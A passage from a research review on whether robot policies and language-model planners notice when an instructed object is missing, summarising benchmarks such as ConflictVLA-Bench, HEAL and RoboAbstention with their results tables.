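They tested KnowNo and two other methods based on conformal prediction, LAP and LofreeCP. LAP also multiplies each option's score by an estimate of whether the action is possible, including whether the objects it mentions are on the list. For comparison, they asked the language model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain". The language models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all old now.

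The methods did badly. In most configurations the robot either almost never asked or almost always did, whatever the type of task. The GPT models usually scored one option much higher than the rest, so the prediction set contained only that option. In most cases, the plain "certain or uncertain" label produced more accurate answers than the conformal methods.

One measure is how often a method's prediction set was larger for the ambiguous instruction than for its clear counterpart. With GPT-4, the figure was 16% of pairs for KnowNo and 20% for LofreeCP. The best result was 44%, for LofreeCP with Llama 3, so even the best method missed the difference in more than half of the pairs. The paper's text says that only LofreeCP reached 10%, but its table shows KnowNo between 16% and 40% when one model both wrote and chose the options.

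This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which limits how often the right option is left out of the set but doesn't cover whether the robot asks at the right moments. A robot that asked about everything would satisfy it. Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on its own kitchen tasks, which have only three or four objects and one step each. Their results were close to the original ones, with 79% success and questions in 80% of tasks.

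*AmbiK* is indirect evidence about a missing shirt, because its ambiguous tasks always have several suitable objects. Absence could be easier to detect than ambiguity, since a program can compare the instruction with the list of objects. It could also be harder, because language models that are overconfident about which mug to use may be just as overconfident about a missing towel.

### Training a policy to object

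The methods described so far need a planner that works in words. A VLA normally outputs only movements, so it cannot ask questions. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained one that can also reply in sentences, using an approach they call Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA).

Hsieh and colleagues started from LLARVA, a vision-language-action model that receives a camera image and a text prompt with the task and the arm's recent joint positions. It outputs the arm's next movement and a line showing where the gripper will go in the image. They took 800 recorded episodes of each of nine tasks from RLBench, a simulated test for robot arms, and mixed false instructions in with the true ones. About 65% of episodes contained a plausible false premise, such as "close the blue safe" when the scene has a jar. Another 20% or so contained an absurd one, such as "open the top elephant". The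 false instructions appeared at 10% of the steps in those episodes.

From these examples IVA learned to detect when an instruction can't be carried out as given. If the instruction is plausible, IVA tells the user that it sees no safe and offers something that is there, asking "Do you mean jar?" If the instruction is absurd, it refuses, reporting that it can't find the elephant and ending the exchange.

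The researchers tested it on 25 new episodes of each task, with the objects in random positions, and compared it with LLARVA trained only on true instructions. LLARVA detected none of the false premises.

| Task | Plausible false premises detected (IVA) | Absurd ones detected (IVA) | Feasible tasks completed (IVA) | Feasible tasks completed (LLARVA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take meat off grill | 100% | 100% | 16% | 4% |
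| Open drawer | 100% | 80% | 32% | 40% |
| Push buttons | 100% | 100% | 36% | 32% |
| Put money in safe | 100% | 100% | 28% | 40% |
| Reach and drag | 100% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
| Slide block | 100% | 100% | 92% | 88% |
| Sweep to dustpan | 100% | 100% | 88% | 60% |
| Turn tap | 100% | 80% | 32% | 40% |
| Close jar | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Learning to object to instructions didn't make the robot worse at feasible tasks on average. IVA completed 42.7% of them and LLARVA 38.7%, a difference well within the variation that Hsieh and colleagues report. IVA did worse on three tasks and better on five, but with 25 episodes per task, those differences could easily be chance.

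The headline figures for this experiment differ between sources. The abstract in the ACL Anthology, the publisher's archive, gives Hsieh and colleagues' gains as 58.89% in detection and 27.89% in successful responses. The preprint abstract of *Do What?* and the published paper itself give 97.56% and 50.78%. The detailed results fit the higher pair. Averaged over both kinds of false premise, IVA detected 97.8% and LLARVA none. Overall success, which averages true and false instructions, was 70.2% for IVA and 19.3% for LLARVA, a gap of 50.9 points. The paper doesn't explain the lower pair, which may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment.

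Either way, the gain is measured against a policy that had never seen an example of an objection, so a score of zero was expected. The detection rate itself is more useful, but there are two reasons not to expect it to reach 98% in a bedroom.

Hsieh and colleagues changed the instructions but not the scenes. Each scene belongs to one of nine tasks that the model saw in training, so the model could learn to match the jar scene with the word "jar" and reject any other noun. To test whether it can tell that a jar is missing, they would have to remove the jar and still say "close the jar". *LIBERO-PRO* made that kind of change by removing the salad dressing.

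The results also don't show how often IVA objects to feasible instructions. A model that objected to everything would detect every false premise. IVA doesn't do that, because it completed some feasible tasks, but it failed at 57% of them, and the published results don't separate failures caused by clumsy movements from those caused by unnecessary questions. The agents in *VLN-NF* that gave up too early show that a model can decline unnecessarily once training adds a new way to decline. IVA also doesn't handle conversations of more than one turn, so nobody answered its questions and the experiment didn't test whether it could act on a reply such as "yes, the jar".

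*RationalVLA* (2025) takes a simpler approach to the same problem. It argues that earlier VLAs have largely lost the language reasoning of the models they were built from, and tend to produce wrong actions when an instruction is defective. Its system pairs a multimodal language model, which interprets the instruction, with a policy that moves the arm. The language model learns two signals to pass to the policy, one to act and the other to reject the instruction based on what the camera shows. The RAMA benchmark tests whether a system can follow unfamiliar instructions and reject defective ones.

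A reject signal stops the arm before it moves, and a programmer can easily log the signal or attach a question to it. But the signal alone doesn't distinguish a missing shirt from a dangerous request, and the owner would want a very different reply to each.

Ask-to-Act, which Ramrakhya and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains an agent to ask questions through reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and receives rewards. The agent has to fetch a particular object in a simulated home after an ambiguous instruction, and may ask questions while it explores. A language model generates the rewards, which encourage the agent to ask few questions and only ones that help. An agent that learns from recordings of people asking questions can pick up what a question sounds like but gets little idea of when one is unnecessary, whereas an agent that loses reward for needless questions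 can learn that directly. But the object that the user wants is always somewhere in the home, so the agent learns to ask which object the user means. It would need episodes with no suitable object, and a reward for establishing that, before it could be expected to ask what the user wants instead.

### When a question does not help

If the owner has left for work, a robot that stops at the first missing shirt and waits for an answer will have folded nothing by the evening. KnowNo doesn't specify what the robot should do when nobody answers, but a rule is easy to add. The robot can fold the rest of the laundry, leave the question for later, and in the meantime do only what the owner could undo. This rule helps much less in an emergency.

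The person the robot asks may not know the answer. A guest can't say whether the towel is an acceptable substitute, and an owner who misremembers where the shirt is will send the robot to the wrong drawer. Ren and colleagues' guarantee does not cover human error. People who are asked too many questions also start saying yes without reading them, so a robot that asks about everything may get consent that means very little. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the substitute is to be wrong and how much harm that would do.

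A less obvious problem is that a question can suggest that the robot is willing to do the task. Suppose an angry teenager tells the robot to cut up his sister's shirt, and the robot can't find it. "I don't see a shirt. Do you mean the blouse?" is an excellent clarification request by the standards of the experiments above, but it also implies that the robot will cut up the blouse if the teenager says yes.

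Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams studied this effect in experiments published in 2018 and 2019. People who saw a robot ask a clarifying question about an immoral command became more inclined to think that the robot would carry it out and that the act was permissible. Jackson and Williams trace the problem to the order in which robots process language. A robot can ask what a phrase refers to before it has checked whether the action is acceptable. Their experiments concerned ambiguous commands, but a robot that asks about a missing object does so at the same early stage.

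Checking the action first solves only part of this, because the robot can't always judge a command until it knows which object the teenager means. Cutting up a shirt is fine if it is his own old one. The robot can still judge each object before offering it as an option, and if cutting up the blouse would be wrong, it should leave the blouse out of its question. If the command is wrong whichever object he means, the robot should say that it won't cut up his sister's clothes, without mentioning that it couldn't find them.

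## Do end-to-end robot policies notice that the object is missing?

A robot has to notice that the shirt is missing before it can search for it, offer a substitute or ask. A VLA normally outputs only movements, so the simplest way to find out whether it notices is to watch the arm.

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by barely visible amounts, and many VLAs complete over 90% of them. *LIBERO-PRO* shows that these high scores prove little. The arm that grasped at the missing salad dressing also picked up a can of alphabet soup when the experimenters put it in the dressing's place. When they put the dressing back and changed the instruction to "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

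These are individual examples. *LIBERO-PRO* gives no rates for them, but it does for moved objects. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 tolerated moves of up to about 0.4 units.

### Eight policies and a missing object

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how often this happens. It kept the LIBERO scenes unchanged and rewrote the instructions so that each contained at least one false premise. There were four types, illustrated here with household examples: an instruction could contradict itself ("fold the shirt and leave it unfolded"), name a missing object, give a false position ("the shirt left of the lamp" when it is on the right), or demand something impossible ("put the wardrobe in the drawer"). Some instructions had several steps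 or several errors. The researchers checked every case by hand and removed faulty ones, such as those where the "missing" object was in the scene.

This left 1,413 instructions. Each came in two versions, with and without an added warning to check the premises, for a total of 2,826 tasks. Eight VLAs attempted every task from five starting states, so each model made 14,130 attempts. The researchers paired each attempt with one in which the same model started from the same state but got the original, valid instruction. They checked whether the arm had completed the original task anyway, and compared the two movements in three ways.

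*Target approach* compares how much closer the gripper came to the original object in each attempt. If A is the largest reduction in distance, then

target approach = min(1, A_false / A_valid).

*Trajectory similarity* compares the two paths after aligning them in time, so that a difference in speed alone doesn't count. If d is the average gap between the aligned paths, then

similarity = exp(−d / 10 cm).

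Identical paths score 100%, and paths that are 5 cm apart on average score 61%.

*Action suppression* is the reduction in the average size of the arm's movements, I:

suppression = max(0, 1 − I_false / I_valid).

An arm that stands still scores 100%, and one that moves as much as usual scores 0%.

The table shows the results for instructions that named an object the robot couldn't ground, without the added warning.

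| Model | Completed with valid instruction | Completed original task anyway | Target approach | Trajectory similarity | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.8% | 32.0% | 88.1% | 53.7% | 27.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 79.0% | 94.5% | 78.8% | 4.8% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 66.0% | 93.9% | 65.8% | 7.4% |
| π0-FAST | 77.3% | 45.2% | 90.7% | 57.5% | 10.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 76.8% | 91.6% | 74.6% | 6.6% |
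| GR00T N1.7 | 93.8% | 78.5% | 94.0% | 74.0% | 8.2% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.2% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 78.7% | 10.2% |
| UniVLA | 79.8% | 60.2% | 91.9% | 68.4% | 9.5% |

When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the models still completed the original task in 64.3% of attempts on average, compared with about 90% when the instruction was valid. The false instructions lowered the completion rate but usually didn't stop a model from doing a task it could do.

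For the user, this is often an unannounced substitution. Asked to put a mug in the basket when there is no mug, the arm may put the salad dressing there instead. It's also a poor way to pick a substitute. COWP chose a bowl to replace a cup because a bowl can hold water, whereas here the arm picks up the dressing because that is what it practised in this scene. (In some of the instructions the missing thing is the destination. The arm then moves the right object to a place that the user didn't name.)

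### A failed task is not a refusal

OpenVLA's gripper still made 88% of its usual approach to the original object. The model completed fewer tasks largely because something went wrong later in the movement, and it is also one of the clumsier models when the instruction is valid. Counting only completed tasks would misleadingly make it look like the most cautious model in the table.

Hou and colleagues call it *Failed Persistence* when the robot keeps pursuing the original task but doesn't complete it. To isolate this pattern, they looked only at pairs in which the model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the false one, across all four types of false premise. Even in these failures, the gripper made 59% to 74% of its usual approach, depending on the model, and action suppression was only 13% to 37%. The paths were also 65% to 85% similar over the first 20 actions, but this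 is weaker evidence because both start from the same position and can't get far apart in 20 small steps.

The failures varied a lot, and Hou and colleagues don't claim that all of them are persistence. Approaching an object may even be reasonable in some cases. If the instruction says the shirt is to the left of the lamp but it is to the right, a helpful person would still go to the shirt. That reasoning doesn't apply when the object is missing. A robot that fumbles the wrong object can also knock it over, a risk it would avoid by not moving.

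The added warning, to check whether the instruction makes sense and to stop if it doesn't, mostly didn't help. Ideally it would have reduced completions only for false instructions, but it reduced them more for valid ones. With OpenVLA, completions fell by 5.4 percentage points for false instructions and by 20.2 for valid ones. With π0-FAST, they fell by 20.8 and 38.8 points. No model improved on all the movement measures. This is probably because nothing in the models' training connected a warning with keeping still, whereas the IVA model of Hsieh and colleagues was trained on false instructions.

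### Why the words have so little influence

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA on LIBERO without instructions. In three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, it did about as well as a model that had instructions.

| Task group | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
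| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene has only one task, so the model can identify the task from an image of the scene alone. In the Goal group, ten tasks, such as putting the bowl on the stove or in the drawer, share the same scene, so the model needs the instruction to distinguish them.

Lian and colleagues express this as an inequality. If v is the picture, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

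I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much information the instruction adds about the action once you have seen the picture. The right side is how uncertain the instruction still is, given the picture. If ten tasks are equally common in a scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If there is only one task, the right side is zero, so the left side is zero too, and the model gains nothing in training by using the instruction.

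The same thing would happen in a bedroom. If every training picture with a shirt on the bed comes with "fold the shirt", and every picture with a towel comes with "fold the towel", then a network that folds whatever is on the bed gets every training example right, but it also folds the towel when somebody asks for a shirt and there is only a towel.

A policy that ignores its instructions can also appear to understand them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, by only 15.6 points. But deleting the instructions left its success rate in the Object group nearly unchanged. When the researchers asked for another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate fell to nearly zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

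*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, which kept the scene fixed, swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible there, and recorded which task the arm completed. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task 97% of the time in the Goal group and at most 1% of the time in the Object group. A single model trained on all four groups showed the same contrast, so training separate models doesn't explain the difference. When the instruction was gibberish, the Goal policy fell back on one default task, which in some cases was turning on the stove.

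π0.5 was less extreme. In the Object group it completed the instructed task in 28% of attempts, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The training method therefore matters as well as the scenes.

Xie and Alanwar also tested whether predictability alone makes a model ignore the words, and it didn't. They trained a model on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every picture, whose colour identified the task. If predictability were enough, the model should have learned to follow the square, but it followed conflicting instructions 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. They attribute this to the underlying model's existing ability to use words, which made learning the squares unnecessary. A predictable layout seems to make it possible for a model to ignore the words, but whether it does also depends on what was easy for it to learn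 first.

### Following the scene or returning to a familiar place

When a robot arm ignores the object in front of it, it can be following either the scene or the instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two by asking six VLAs for a different object in a familiar scene and recording where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location used in the scene's original task, which Zhang and colleagues call a *scene shortcut*. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. This is an *instruction shortcut*.

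The two shortcuts lead to different mistakes when a shirt is missing. With a scene shortcut, the robot does the room's usual task, such as folding a towel. With an instruction shortcut, it reaches for the place where shirts lay in training and closes its gripper on whatever is there, which may be a pillowcase or nothing. Either shortcut could explain the salad-dressing example in *LIBERO-PRO*, because the scene's usual task began at the dressing's usual place.

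An instruction shortcut also needs a word that the model associates with a place. If the instruction names something the model never handled in training, the model may have only the scene to guide it. This could explain why π0.5 looks more dependent on the scene in some other tests. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a test made of instructions that are possible in a familiar scene but that the model had rarely or never practised there. Many of them name objects that were only in the background during training, or that the model had never seen. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the scene's original task in 60.9%.

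Fang and colleagues then removed the original task's object from some of these scenes and left the requested one. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A familiar object can therefore draw the arm away from the right one. For example, a robot asked to fold an unfamiliar shirt might fold a familiar towel instead, even though the shirt is there.

The network may still contain useful information about the requested object. In π0.5, Zhang and colleagues found that the parts of the network that process an object's name attend to the object's new position after it moves, although the arm usually goes to the old one. They then separately blocked two routes from the instruction to the movement, one through the image, where the name can pick out an object, and one directly from the words to the action. With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking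 the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. The model can therefore locate the moved object, but the arm often goes to a remembered location instead.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar result. It tests π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, in simulation and with real scenes, changing only the requested object. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, one can read the requested object's identity from the network's activity even when the arm reaches for something else. A robot builder could try to detect in a similar way that the requested object is missing, and then stop the arm. That would require a signal that the object is absent, which is different from a record of which object the user requested.

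Any internal signal that the object is missing may be weak. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 by copying internal activity from one run into another and observing how the action changed. Both models responded strongly to empty instructions and directional words, but comparatively little to the names of absent objects.

### Proposed repairs

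Several groups have tried to give the words more influence. Fang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

Suppose the arm would move 2 cm towards the towel without an instruction, but only 1 cm with "fold the shirt". With ω = 1.5, the value that Fang and colleagues use for π0.5, it moves 2 + 1.5 × (1 − 2) = 0.5 cm. The movement without an instruction can come from the same VLA with the words deleted, or from a second network that never received instructions. Using a second network works better but roughly doubles the memory needed.

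CAG amplifies everything that the words do, including the instruction shortcut. Zhang and colleagues tried it on π0.5 after moving the objects. For alphabet soup, the number of attempts in which the arm went to the right object fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the others ended at the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Their own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one. π0.5 builds each movement by refining random noise in small steps, and PSG adjusts the direction v of every step:

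v_new = v + 5 v_image − v_direct,

where v_image and v_direct are the contributions of the two routes, each estimated by blocking part or all of that route and measuring the change. PSG needs no retraining, and success in the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

LangForce instead changes the training. It rewards the model when the picture and the model's internal representation of the action together predict the instruction better than the picture alone. A model that does the same thing whatever the user says gets no such reward.

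| Repair | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAG, same VLA with words deleted | New tasks in familiar scenes (LIBERO-CF) | 13.2% | 16.8% |
| CAG, second network | New tasks in familiar scenes (LIBERO-CF) | 13.2% | 21.7% |
| PSG | Tasks with moved objects (*LIBERO-PRO*, Object group) | 16.6% | 40.8% |
| LangForce | Picking and placing vegetables with a real arm | 59.2% | 80.8% |

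The methods can't be ranked from this table because their tests differ too much. More importantly, the requested object was present in every test. A better link between the word and the object helps the arm reach a shirt that is there, but none of these methods gives the robot a way to conclude that the shirt is missing. If it is missing, CAG may have almost no difference to amplify, and the arm still moves.

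ICBench, another test from 2026, addresses the problem more directly. According to Hou and colleagues, it checks whether policies still carry out a task that the scene supports when the instruction contradicts the scene. It reports mainly task outcomes and some representative trajectories, so it provides less evidence about whether a failed attempt was a refusal.

### Real robots and broader training

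The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly all of it concerns models fine-tuned on LIBERO, which has only 40 tasks, most of which can be identified from the layout alone. A model trained on thousands of homes would be more likely to rely on the instruction. Lian and colleagues' results partly support this. They also trained a model without instructions on two large and varied collections of real robot recordings. Its average error in predicting the recorded movements was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a model with instructions. The gap is large enough to suggest that the instructions helped, although Lian and colleagues describe the two errors as comparable. In new simulated scenes, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the model with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time.

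Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real arm. They took a version already trained on a broad set of recordings and fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one of each alternative. It picked up a cube in 50% of attempts and a small basketball in 60%, though it had seen neither during fine-tuning. In four of its five failures with the cube, it did the familiar task instead. In another test, three identical cups stood in a row and the model had been fine-tuned mostly on the middle one. When asked for the left cup, it went for that cup in only 20% of attempts, and when asked for the right cup, it did so in 30%.

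Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) report the most direct real-world test of a missing object in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*. They put a single item on a table, such as a ketchup bottle, and asked the robot to put a different one, such as mustard, in the bin. The right response was to leave the ketchup alone. They tried every combination of four items 20 times each with π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. For most mismatched pairs, the policies picked up the wrong item at high rates, often over 75% of the time.

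The failure with the ketchup resembles the one with the towel, and it shows that the problem also occurs outside simulation. However, the training made this failure especially likely. Vo and colleagues had fine-tuned the policies on 2,000 demonstrations, and in each one the only item on the table was the one named in the instruction. The policies could do every demonstrated task perfectly by picking up whatever was there. People who adapt a robot to their own workplace may well record demonstrations this way, so the result matters in practice, but it doesn't show what a generalist policy would do without such fine-tuning.

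Vo and colleagues' remedy, OBEYED-VLA, adds a separate grounding step before the policy. One model outlines and numbers every object in the camera image, and a VLM selects the numbers that match the objects in the instruction. The system then blanks out everything else and gives the policy only the shapes of the selected objects. With seven other items on the table, policies with this step picked the right one about 80% of the time, while ordinary policies fell below 10%. Vo and colleagues also report a substantial improvement when the requested item was missing. In that case the VLM should select no object to pick up, so the policy has nothing to grasp.

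The arm then stays away from the ketchup but doesn't tell the user why. A programmer could use the VLM's empty selection to make the robot report that the mustard is missing.

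## Do language-model planners notice that the object is missing?

A planner that works in words can write "there is no shirt here", which a VLA normally can't. Researchers can also read its plan instead of inferring from the arm's movements what the robot was going to do. But planners often write a plan for the missing object anyway, sometimes right after writing that it isn't there.

### Planning from a list of objects

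In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave planners a text list of the objects in the scene, so poor vision couldn't cause a mistake. Each entry gives an object's name, its current state and the states it can take. The language model reads the list and a task description, then writes the goals. A goal can be a state ("the washing machine is on") or a relation ("the soap is inside the washing machine"). In a full system, other components would then work out the actions.

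The researchers took tasks from an existing benchmark in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and made the task and the list disagree in four ways:

- They mentioned an absent object in the instruction without changing the task itself, for example by adding a warning not to bump into the printer.
- They removed an object that the task needs from the list.
- They replaced names on the list with synonyms, such as "washer" for "washing machine".
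- They swapped the whole list for one from an unrelated scene, so that none of the needed objects was left.

This gave them 2,574 cases, which they used to test 12 language models. Their main measure is the share of invented objects among all the objects that a model mentions:

C = (mentioned objects that are not in the scene) / (all mentioned objects).

If a model's goals mention a shirt and a chest, and only the chest exists, C is 50%. Another measure, the share of the missing objects that each model mentioned, doesn't depend on how many other objects are in the goals. The table shows results for the larger models in VirtualHome.

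| Model | C, matching list | C, needed object removed | C, whole list swapped | Missing objects mentioned, whole list swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 22.8% | 37.6% | 60.1% |
| Mistral Large | 1.6% | 21.1% | 47.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 7.6% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 16.6% | 14.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 22.4% | 36.0% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 20.1% |

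All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. They rarely invented anything when the list matched the task, so they can read a list. But most of them still wrote goals for the missing objects when the list contained nothing they needed.

In BEHAVIOR, the models mentioned far fewer of the missing objects. When the whole list was swapped, the rate was 12.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to how the tasks are worded. BEHAVIOR's descriptions name each object and where it should go. In a VirtualHome task such as writing an email, the model has to fill in the computer and the keyboard. "Fold a shirt" also names its object, so a planner may handle it somewhat better than the table suggests.

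Some of these inventions are harmless. When warned about the printer, one model set the goal of not touching it, which a robot achieves automatically in a room without a printer. When the list contained synonyms, C was 31.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because using the old name for an object that was there also counts as an invention. An owner wouldn't care whether the robot says "pail" or "bucket", but a planning program that looks up "bucket" in a list that has "pail" instead wouldn't find it.

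Two small models trained to reason at length show how an absent object can get into the goals. The task was to load a washing machine, and the object list contained only a table, a cupboard and a plate. One model noted that the washing machine wasn't listed, then reasoned that it was "implied because the task involves loading clothes into it" and should probably be included. In Strawson's terms, the model took the speaker's presupposition as evidence that the machine exists. That is often sensible in conversation, since people usually know what is in their own homes, but a planner that does this can't correct an owner who is mistaken.

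### Turning on the shower instead

A plan that mentions only objects on the list can still be wrong. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a scene with only a bathroom and a shower, a model set the goal of turning on the shower. Asked to pick up a cat, a model wrote that there was no cat and planned to pick up a pair of trousers instead. Asked to wax the dust off a vehicle, the model planned to remove the dust from a bed and a door.

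These are all substitutions rather than inventions, because the shower, the trousers, the bed and the door were on the list. They are poor substitutions, since a shower and a washing machine both use water and have a switch but have little else in common.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore counted how many of the outputs with no invented objects were refusals or empty plans, which they consider the right response when needed objects are missing.

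| Model | Declined, needed object removed | Declined, whole list swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.1% | 19.0% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 17.3% |

The first column probably makes the models look worse than they are. If only the soap is missing, a robot that loads the washing machine and tells its owner about the soap has done something useful, but its plan counts as a failure. The second column is closer to the case of the missing shirt, because a robot can't do any part of "fold a shirt" without a shirt. Even in that column, three of the five models declined less than half the time.

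Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the only model that sometimes explained its refusal. The others returned empty plans, which keep the shower off but leave the owner without an explanation.

### Letting the model correct itself

The researchers also let three smaller models revise their answers after feedback. In one version, they told the models only that the answer didn't match the scene. In the other, they named the invented objects and pointed out that the scene didn't contain them. The figures are the share of missing objects that the models mentioned when the whole list had been swapped.

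| Model | First answer | After general feedback | After feedback naming the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.8% | 60.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 70.7% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

Naming the objects helped a lot, but the models still mentioned between a quarter and two-fifths of the missing objects. The same feedback nearly solved the easier problem of objects like the printer, cutting mentions of them from 60.5% to zero for Llama-3-8B. This is probably because a model can leave out the printer and still have a task to plan, but would have to give up the task without the washing machine.

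The second kind of feedback requires a program that compares the answer with the list. Once that program finds that the washing machine is missing, it might as well stop the plan and have the robot ask the owner.

### Planning from a picture

Many newer planners use a camera image instead of a list. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested six such models on a set of instructions called RoboAbstention. They gave each model a photograph, an instruction and a prompt describing it as a robot that can see, move around and handle objects. In the prompt, they asked what the model would do to complete the task and didn't mention declining.

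The researchers took 250 photographs from each of five collections used in robotics research. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each photograph in a fixed format, listing the visible objects with their states and locations, and named some everyday objects that were absent. Fixed rules then picked out details that could be used to write impossible or unclear instructions, such as two bowls of the same colour, and 171 sentence templates turned these details into instructions. The researchers kept at most one instruction of each type per photograph, which left 6,069. These include contradictions, requests for a "favorite" drink, questions about how an orange smells, and 1,250 requests for something that isn't in the photograph, such as a rubber duck.

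GPT-5.4 Mini then classified each response as a plan to act or an abstention. Its labels matched human judgments on 97.5% of 200 sampled responses.

| Model | Abstained, missing object | Abstained, ambiguous object | Abstained, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 6.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 2.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 31.7% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
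| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 12.9% |

These figures describe models available in May 2026. They handled missing objects better than any other type of problem, averaging 41.3%, compared with 2.6% for ambiguous objects. *AmbiK* had left open whether absence is easier to detect than ambiguity, and for these models it clearly is. The low figures for ambiguity are less worrying than they look, because a robot can often use either of two identical red bowls.

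Neither specialisation nor size seems to help. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Google's model for planning robot tasks, abstained less than half as often as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash when an object was missing. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the full model abstained 10.4% of the time, Mini 12.7% and Nano, the smallest, 9.8%.

The test is easier in one respect than noticing a missing object in a bedroom. The researchers asked for absent objects that would be surprising in the scene, so that nobody could confuse them with something visible. It is much easier to tell that a workbench has no rubber duck on it than that a bed with a towel on it has no shirt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have had an advantage, because the missing objects were ones it had already judged absent.

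The scoring is too strict in another respect. If a model answers that it doesn't see the mug and would first look around for it, the judge counts this as abstaining. If the model adds that it would pick up the mug once it found it, the judge usually counts the answer as acting, although it may be the best answer when the mug could be in a cupboard. Yeke and colleagues found 287 failures of this kind by GPT-5.4 across all types of instruction. Even if all 287 concerned missing objects and counted as correct, GPT-5.4's figure would rise only from 10.4% to 33.4%.

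GPT-5.4 made worse mistakes in the other groups. In 430 cases, it invented a target, such as a red card next to a box, and described picking it up and handing it over. In 90 cases, it substituted a lookalike, such as a toy apple for a real one.

### Giving the planner permission to decline

A planner may respond with a plan simply because its prompt asks it to describe how it would complete the task. Yeke and colleagues tested this on 1,000 of the instructions by changing the prompt. One version stated that abstaining is a valid response and listed the situations that call for it. Another gave examples of good responses, and a third did both.

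| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 abstained | GPT-5.4 Mini abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Rules for abstaining | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Rules and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

A few paragraphs of text changed these planners' behaviour almost completely, whereas most of the VLAs that Hou and colleagues tested benefited little from a warning to check the instruction. The planners evidently have much of the ability they need but don't use it by default.

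However, it is unclear how good the new behaviour is, because every scored instruction was one that should lead to abstention. A planner that refused everything would score 100%. The prompts include an instruction to carry out clear and feasible tasks, and an example of one, but the experiment didn't measure whether the models still carried out such tasks. The rules also list the same types of problem as the test, so the models were told what to look for.

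One of the rules also relies on the closed-world assumption, because the robot must abstain whenever the requested object is not visible in the image, even if the object could be in a drawer.

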